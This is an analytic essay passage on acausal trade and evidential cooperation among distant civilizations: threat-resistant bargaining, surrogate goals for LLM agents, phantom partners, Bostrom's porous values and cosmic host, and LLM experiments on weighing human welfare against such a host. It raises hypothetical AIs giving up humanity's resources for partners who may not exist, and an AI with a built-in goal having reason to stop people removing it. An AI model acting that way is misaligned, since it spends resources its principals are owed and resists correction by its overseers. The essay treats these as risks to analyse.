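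Yudkowsky's reply to Kokotajlo proposes a rule that reduces the loss from misjudging a fair bargainer. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more. If A had followed this rule with the fair bargainer who asked for 0.6, she would have expected about 0.33, and her mistake would have lost her about 0.07 instead of 0.4. The probability of acceptance falls as the demand grows, so A would accept a demand for 0.7 at most 71% of the time.

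He admits he cannot derive a general solution from first principles. To use the rule, A also needs an idea of what is fair, which requires knowing how much each outcome is worth to both sides. She may know that about a neighbor, but she is unlikely to know it about a distant civilization.

### Do threat-makers belong in the compromise?

Oesterheld excludes only agents who don't practise ECL, so repugnant values alone don't exclude anyone. He imagines a donation game among twenty pure sadists whose prizes are hours of torturing a slave. Each sadist who reasons like the others should cooperate, because they will then all get more hours of torturing. This is morally terrible, but the same reasoning earns each player $38 in the original game.

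Great power isn't a reason to exclude a civilization either. In another example, the leader of an advanced civilization meets a weak one, and advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. If the leader's decision correlates strongly enough with the decisions of other civilizations, including stronger ones, the leader has good reason to refuse. Powerful civilizations can therefore be cooperators as long as they don't use their power to extract better terms.

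The way threat-makers make decisions counts against them. An agent who demands extra weight isn't maximizing the common compromise function, so helping that agent provides little evidence that cooperators will help in return. But the correlation between agents' decisions comes in degrees, and the weaker it is, the more a gift must benefit its recipient, as in the donation game. In a symmetrical two-player case, if cooperating raises the probability that a threat-maker cooperates by only five percentage points, giving up one unit is worthwhile only if the threat-maker gains more than 20 units.

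A suffering-reducer can exclude threat-makers and still give weight to what they value. The artists who threaten to create suffering don't want suffering for its own sake, and many peaceful agents presumably want the same galleries. When she sets the weight of art, she should count the peaceful agents and ignore both the number of threat-makers and the damage they could do. The threat-makers will still benefit as free riders, but no more than they would have without the threat.

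The case is different if someone truly wants what she most wants to prevent. Like the queen and king who wanted only paperclips and staples, the two then have nothing to trade. With exactly opposite utility functions, the compromise is

λ₁u + λ₂(−u) = (λ₁ − λ₂)u.

With equal weights, the two value systems cancel out and the compromise favors neither. If λ₂, the weight on the second agent's values, is even slightly larger, the compromise favors exactly what the first agent wants to avoid. Overestimating how many sadists there are could therefore lead a suffering-reducer to cause suffering, while she loses nothing by leaving them out. Agents who disagree about only one thing may still trade over others.

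Oesterheld also warns against spending much time on how others might cheat. Under ECL, doing so is evidence that correlated agents are wasting their time in the same way.

### Making threats less harmful

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that redirects threats towards something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob's AI agent could care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, Bob suffers no harm.

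Alice must believe that the agent cares about the surrogate, and the new threat must be as burdensome for her as the old one. Bob needs to know how burdensome each threat would be for her, but not how strong her bargaining position is or what she ultimately wants. She might still make the original threat, since the agent treats both alike. Bob could discourage this by making the agent somewhat less willing to give in to that threat.

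Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether agents built on language models respond to surrogate threats the same way they respond to ordinary ones. Two methods worked much better than simply instructing the model to do so. One was to train the model further on suitable examples. The other used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. It also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. All the additional training used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

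A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats but not the threat-maker's weight. If A gives up 0.7 in nine cases out of ten and refuses in the tenth, which leaves her at −0.4, she averages 0.23. With a surrogate goal, refusing leaves her at 0 and her average rises to 0.27, still far below the 0.5 she would get if nobody threatened her.

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a joint commitment that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original game. It describes a game of chicken between two drivers. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second driver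 also has a third option, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this option alone, but it produces the largest total, which the drivers can share by paying each other.

Before playing, the drivers agree to choose between tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and to let the tokens determine what they actually do and what they pay each other. Their agreement turns a payoff of v in the original game into 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 from a crash, a driver who alone swerves gets 3 instead of 1, and nobody does worse in any outcome. Because the token game has the same structure as the original, the drivers can expect to play it the same way, so they needn't agree on who would have won.

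This requires the players to know each other's payoffs and make binding commitments together, and distant civilizations can do neither. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) replaces the joint agreement with computer programs that can respond to each other's inner workings. If the programs are heading for a wasteful outcome, they renegotiate towards a better one. This is meant to guarantee each player at least the *Pareto meet minimum*, its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the game of chicken without the third option, that minimum is 1 rather than −9. When A and B divide one unit, it is 0, so renegotiation could save A from −0.4 but wouldn't restore her equal share. The approach is also a form of conditional trade rather than plain ECL, because the programs read each other.

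### Bargaining rules and norms that resist threats

A bargaining rule could instead ignore threats. Treutlein points to the ROSE value, which a forum author called Diffractor developed in 2022. It averages the players' results over the different orders in which they could take the initiative. Giving players buttons that destroy each other's utility without benefiting whoever presses them doesn't change the result. B would therefore gain nothing from its power to push A down to −0.4.

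The rule is less resistant to threats that the threat-maker would benefit from carrying out. If an act would earn B $10 and cost A $100, A still pays B about $10 not to do it. But B can't get more money by making the act more harmful to A, as it could under a rule that rewards damage.

A commenter's example shows how this resistance can hurt honest traders. A baker who has already made a loaf can sell it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him only about a cent, even if the ingredients cost $1. He can avoid this by bargaining before he bakes, when he can still save that dollar, and the price is then about $1.01. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, and the players might disagree about which one to use. To calculate any of them, an agent needs to know everyone's utility functions and options, which is the information missing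 in ECL.

Andrew Critch's *acausal normalcy* relies less on such details. Critch thinks civilizations should look for norms that many others would also endorse, rather than bargain with one partner at a time. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilization's consent before visiting it or sending copies of oneself into its surroundings. Civilizations could support these norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. He thinks fixating on worst-case partners is a poor way to find good trades.

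Wei Dai, a commenter, asks why civilizations wouldn't simply merge their utility functions. Critch answers that merging is a vulnerable step, because the other side may have turned itself into a "utility monster" with exaggerated preferences. The danger depends on how they merge. In the square-root model with two equally common value systems, if the civilizations add their utilities and B multiplies its own by ten, A gets 0.10 instead of 0.707. Nash's solution multiplies the gains instead, so the exaggeration has no effect. But those gains are measured from a disagreement point, so the solution can still reward threats.

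Another commenter on *acausal normalcy* supposes that anyone who tries to exploit these norms automatically drops out of the set of cooperators, as in ECL. Exploiters would then lose their claim to help, but they could still do harm. Following the norms also requires some idea of what most civilizations would accept, though not detailed knowledge of each one's values. Wei Dai doubts that humans can work this out. He expects many civilizations to create AI systems with goals they never intended, and those systems may make up most of the population whose agreement matters.

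## Giving up human values for partners who may not exist

An AI that manages resources for humanity might accept ECL and conclude that many distant civilizations value intricate crystals. It could then turn a fifth of a galaxy into crystals, expecting those civilizations to serve human values in return. If no civilization wants crystals, or if the ones that want them reason nothing like the AI, humans will have given up part of their future and gained nothing.

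Humans would also give up some things that distant civilizations cannot compensate them for. A remote civilization that creates happy beings benefits someone who values happiness anywhere, but not someone who wants her own children to live well, because only agents near Earth can help those children. An AI that overlooked this difference could trade away human concerns for nothing, even if its partners were real.

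### How phantoms dilute the compromise

In the square-root model with two equally common value systems, each gets 0.5 without trade and 0.707 if every civilization splits its resources equally. Now let every civilization also believe in m phantom value systems, and give each phantom the same weight as a real one. Resources then divide into 2 + m equal shares, and each real value system gets

√(1 / (2 + m)) = 1 / √(2 + m).

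| Phantoms (m) | Each real value system gets | Compared with no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | +41% |
| 1 | 0.577 | +15% |
| 2 | 0.500 | no change |
| 7 | 0.333 | −33% |
| 98 | 0.100 | −80% |

Cooperating with a single phantom value system, one that no civilization actually holds, removes almost two thirds of the gains from trade, and adding a second removes the rest. With three or more, both real value systems do worse than they would without ECL.

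A compromise among more real value systems can include more phantom ones, which no civilization holds, and still benefit its real members. If n real value systems are equally common and the compromise also includes m phantoms, each real one gets 1/n without trade and 1/√(n + m) with it. Cooperation is therefore better as long as m is below n² − n, which is 2 when there are two real value systems and 90 when there are ten.

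The damage also depends on how the agents spread their mistaken belief. If phantoms have half of the total weight, each real value system gets 0.408 when one phantom has all of that half, but 0.674 when twenty phantoms share it equally. Confidence in one imaginary civilization therefore does more harm than spreading the same weight over many. The difference is larger with linear returns, where the single phantom, which has twice the weight of either real value system, would get everything, while the twenty small ones would get nothing.

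### The double decrease

An AI that doubts whether its partners exist can protect itself by giving less. But if the partners have the same doubt, they will give less too. The researcher Stuart Armstrong called this the "double decrease" in *Acausal trade*, his 2017 series of forum posts.

His example has two agents who cannot interact. Each can raise the other's utility, and the help becomes more expensive as it grows: after x units, the next bit costs x per unit. If both agents certainly exist, each should keep helping until the marginal cost reaches 1, since beyond that point a unit of help costs more than the unit it brings in return. Each then gives 1 unit at a cost of

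∫₀¹ x dx = 1/2,

and comes out ahead by 1/2.

Now let q be the probability that the other agent exists. A unit of help brings back only q units on average, so each agent stops when the marginal cost reaches q. It gives q units at a cost of q²/2, and with probability q it receives q units. Its expected gain is

q × q − q²/2 = q²/2.

If q is 50%, the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If q is 10%, it falls to 0.005, a hundredth of what it was under certainty. Doubts about what a partner wants, or whether it will cooperate, have a similar effect.

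Armstrong also considers larger groups whose members all know that the others exist. With n partners, each agent gains n/2, so losing one partner removes only that partner's contribution. But if a single act can help several value systems using fewer resources than separate acts would, losing a partner also makes it less worthwhile to help those who remain, and the double decrease returns.

The same example shows what happens when both agents misjudge the probability. If they act as though it were r when it is really q, each gives r units at a cost of r²/2, and expects

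qr − r²/2 = q²/2 − (r − q)²/2.

Overestimating and underestimating by the same amount are equally harmful, and trading leaves the agents worse off than not trading when r is more than twice q. Whether refusing to trade is worse than feeling certain of each other depends on q. If q is 10%, agents who refuse to trade forgo a gain of 0.005, while agents who feel certain lose 0.4 on average. If q is 90%, refusing to trade forgoes 0.405, while feeling certain reduces the gain by only 0.005.

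### A wager on a large universe

The number of possible partners may make up for their improbability. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues similarly argue that an altruist who thinks causal decision theory is probably right should usually follow evidential decision theory anyway, because so much more is at stake if the evidential theory is right.

In their example, one box certainly holds a dose of a life-saving cure. A second box holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the altruist to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. According to evidential decision theory, taking only the second box saves 8.8 more lives on average than taking both. According to causal decision theory, taking both saves one more life. An altruist who gives the evidential theory a 1% chance of being right would compare an expected gain of 0.088 lives from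 taking only the second box with 0.99 from taking both, and would take both.

Correlated agents elsewhere raise the stakes only under the evidential theory. If the altruist's taking one box raises the probability that each of 1,025 others does the same by one percentage point, then taking one box is the better choice even at 1% credence in the evidential theory. MacAskill and colleagues consider far larger numbers of correlated agents plausible, given how many people may live in the future.

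They acknowledge several weak points. It is an open question whether someone who doubts her decision theory should hedge between theories at all. They also assume that agents who tend to choose as the altruist does outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite. An infinite universe raises another problem, because ordinary arithmetic gives the same infinite total whether each copy of the altruist saves ten lives or one. Comparing expected value within larger and larger regions around the altruist avoids this, but conflicts with the very plausible principle that if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some and worse for none, that world is better.

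The low probability in this wager is the chance that evidential decision theory is right, rather than the chance that partners exist. The correlated agents in the main example also save lives, which the altruist wants them to do. So the wager says nothing directly about trade between value systems. (In one variant the altruist has an evil twin who faces the same kind of choice for half the money and gives the proceeds to an "anti-charity", which halves what the evidential theory has at stake.)

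Someone could extend the wager by telling an AI to act as if partners exist because its decision would matter much more if they do. For example, giving might waste 1 unit if humans are alone, but gain a billion units if there are a billion real partners. A one-in-a-million chance that those partners exist would then add 1,000 units of expected value, and giving would look like an easy choice.

The comparison leaves out the possibility of a large universe in which a billion correlated civilizations all share the AI's values and all believe in the same nonexistent partners. If they all give, they waste a billion units. The extended wager may justify ignoring the small universe, but the AI must still compare a large universe where the partners exist with one where they don't, and it can't use size to tell which one it is in.

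In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor objects to wagers on scale. He argues that ECL secures at most a proportionate share of other agents' attention, and that each new value system shrinks this share by taking up some of everyone's attention. The smaller share offsets the wider scope of one's own decisions.

Gloor's reply is too strong if newcomers bring enough resources and returns diminish. In the square-root model, cooperation between two value systems makes each 41% better off. With ten, each gets only a tenth of every civilization's resources but is still 216% better off than without cooperation. Phantom partners take a share and contribute nothing, so Gloor's reply fully applies to them.

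It also does not rule out one wager, which Oesterheld points out in a comment that Gloor includes. Suppose that on a strict view of correlation, ten agents with your values are correlated with you and nobody else is. On a looser view, a million agents with your values and 200,000 with other values are correlated with you. You should bet heavily on the looser view, since your decision matters far more if it is true. The extra agents who share your values don't add new values for anyone to divide their attention among, and the view that includes them also includes the agents with other values.

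That bet still justifies only a little trade, because only one in six of the correlated agents has different values. If those agents face the same proportions in reverse, each side in the square-root model should give away about 4% of its resources, and each gains about 2% in value.

### Offering influence to distant superintelligences

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests letting distant minds influence an AI for another reason, as insurance in case humans fail to give it the right values. He worries that human values may be too complicated to program in time. An AI that wanted only paperclips would waste everything humans might have had. If it also wanted something from alien superintelligences, and some of them cared about the species that build AIs, those superintelligences might get it to look after us.

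To make this possible, he would give the AI a *porous value*, which is something it wants in a great many places but can provide in its own with very few resources. His example is a small data file, which he calls a cookie. The AI can't create cookies in distant regions, so it has a reason to let alien superintelligences influence what it does here if they create cookies there. This is conditional acausal trade rather than ECL.

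Let U₁ be the AI's main goal and U₂ the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming U₁ isn't negative, the AI maximizes

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where γ sets the importance of cookies. If γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, it would give up about 0.1% of them, or 10⁸, to raise U₂ by one percentage point. (Bostrom writes 10⁹, which doesn't follow from his formula.) He then supposes that the alien AIs capture 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have any concern for humans, and that this concern has 1% of the influence within that group. Humans would end up with 100 galaxies, or 1,000 by his figure.

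These percentages are guesses, and if none of the alien AIs cares about humans, humans get nothing. The gamble is still reasonable as a fallback, because an AI that wanted only paperclips would have left humans nothing anyway. It would also let distant minds trade for help on Earth through the local AI, which, unlike them, knows about particular people here.

The case is weaker if U₁ already represents human values well. With γ at 0.1, the AI would give up as much as 9% of U₁ to move U₂ from 0 to 1, and if it was wrong about its partners, it would get nothing in return. Bostrom accepts a "fractional dilution" of this kind as long as the added values are at worst neutral. He thinks some human values need only a modest share of astronomical resources. Hedonistic utilitarians value every additional happy mind equally, so they would count the whole loss.

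The scheme also depends on how common alien AIs are. If U₂ measured the fraction of regions containing a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ had a superintelligence, no trade could change U₂ noticeably and the AI would ignore U₂. Measuring the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie avoids this but gives them a reason to copy themselves, so Bostrom would count only those that arose independently. If superintelligences are extremely numerous, each one's share of influence shrinks until it is worth no more than the cookie, so he would have the AI care only about a fixed number of its nearest neighbors.

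Designers can't easily restrict the offer to human-like partners either. Bostrom considers making the human genome the cookie, so that only AIs from a species like ours could find it. A small universe probably contains no other species with that genome, and a universe large enough to contain one would also contain AIs looking for almost every other plausible genome. Aliens could then make almost any genome and expect some AI to trade for it.

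### Deferring to a cosmic host

A later proposal goes beyond trade. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) suggests that humanity should build AI that respects the norms of a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. These could be advanced civilizations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god, for example. He thinks such a host probably exists, since it could exist in several different ways.

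Some of his reasons for deferring to the host are prudential, since the host might treat us according to how we act. Others are moral. For example, if travelers share a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open, they may have a duty to leave it open, even if they are strong enough to close it. He adds that a host that knows far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality. He therefore finds it potentially objectionable and unwise to care only about humans and other life on Earth.

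These reasons depend on the estimate in different ways. If there is no host, nobody can reward deference, and the compartment is empty. If there is one, an AI still has to know what the host wants. Bostrom allows that the host's members may be in conflict, and he doesn't know how their norms would weigh each civilization. The norms might give every civilization an equal vote, assign votes in proportion to energy, or give extra votes to those that came first. He thinks we shouldn't simply insist on the scheme we find fairest.

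Advanced civilizations could also exist without belonging to a cosmic host. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum post from early 2026, lists possibilities from the literature. Some civilizations might hide for fear of attack, or have no interest in what happens elsewhere. Others might lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. An agent that counted them all as partners would again overestimate how many partners it has.

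### Reversible help and permanent goals

Oesterheld prefers to let an AI reason its own way to cooperation, but humans could also write a compromise utility function directly into it. The AI would then serve distant values even if it never worked out that distant places exist or that it is correlated with anyone there.

An AI that makes crystals in the hope of getting something back will stop when it learns that its partner is a phantom and nobody wants the crystals. An AI whose own goals include crystals will keep making them even in an empty universe. It will also have a reason to prevent anyone from removing that goal, since there would then be fewer crystals.

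The square-root model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. As before, an equal split gains 0.207 if the partner exists and does the same, and loses 0.293 if the partner does not exist. Suppose the AI learns whether the partner exists after spending 5% of its resources.

| Policy | 20% chance the partner is real | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in an equal split permanently | −0.193 | −0.043 | 0.107 |
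| Split equally now, stop if the partner is a phantom | 0.030 | 0.096 | 0.163 |
| Wait, then split equally if the partner is real | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.157 |

Permanent goals do worst in every column. Helping at once and waiting do about equally well, because little is at stake before the AI learns the truth. But if it never learns the truth, permanent goals and helping at once are identical, and waiting gains nothing. The advantage of reversible help therefore depends on what better-informed successors can infer from local evidence.

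Stopping also doesn't let the AI recover the resources it has already used. The AI can use the next galaxy differently, but if it let humanity die out to free resources for its partners, it could not undo that.

Bostrom gives a reason not to leave every decision to a wiser future civilization. Such a civilization might be better placed to decide, but it might no longer be willing to follow cosmic norms. Some prudential reasons for following them may also depend on uncertainties that later knowledge removes. His reasoning resembles the case for committing to cooperate before learning who benefits.

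An AI could keep such a commitment and still stop helping partners that turn out not to exist. But it would have to keep helping real partners even after learning that the compromise serves human values less well than the AI had hoped.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* lists a preference for reversible choices as one of the norms that cooperative civilizations might share. If that guess is right, any partners that do exist might disapprove of an AI whose makers had permanently fixed its goals for the partners' sake.

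### How AI models respond to such cases

The same post reports early experiments on how AI models weigh human welfare against the supposed interests of a cosmic host. Several language models, acting as delegates with different philosophical views, proposed amendments to a short set of principles for an AI. Another model merged these into two constitutions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance. The 90% constitution gave much less weight to human welfare, as the experimenter had expected.

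Models then read a constitution and responded to 30 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma had answers that favored human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the cosmic host. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, while Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favored human welfare. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer, and chose answers that favored the host more often under the 90% constitution. A constitution that relied explicitly on ECL seemed to shift behavior most.

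Changing the stated probability of a host was therefore enough to make at least one model favor humans less often. But the experiment supplied that probability, so it didn't test whether a model would notice that its partners might not exist. In separate conversations about Bostrom's draft, some models objected that the idea could hide political questions about AI behind a highly speculative entity.

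The post presents these results as preliminary. Language models helped write the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, so the models taking the test had probably seen similar material in training. Their answers may also reflect how they handle long documents rather than a stable view about distant civilizations. An AI's answer to a story is weak evidence of what it would do with real resources, and the author plans to test models in a game where their decisions have consequences. All three developers have since released newer models.
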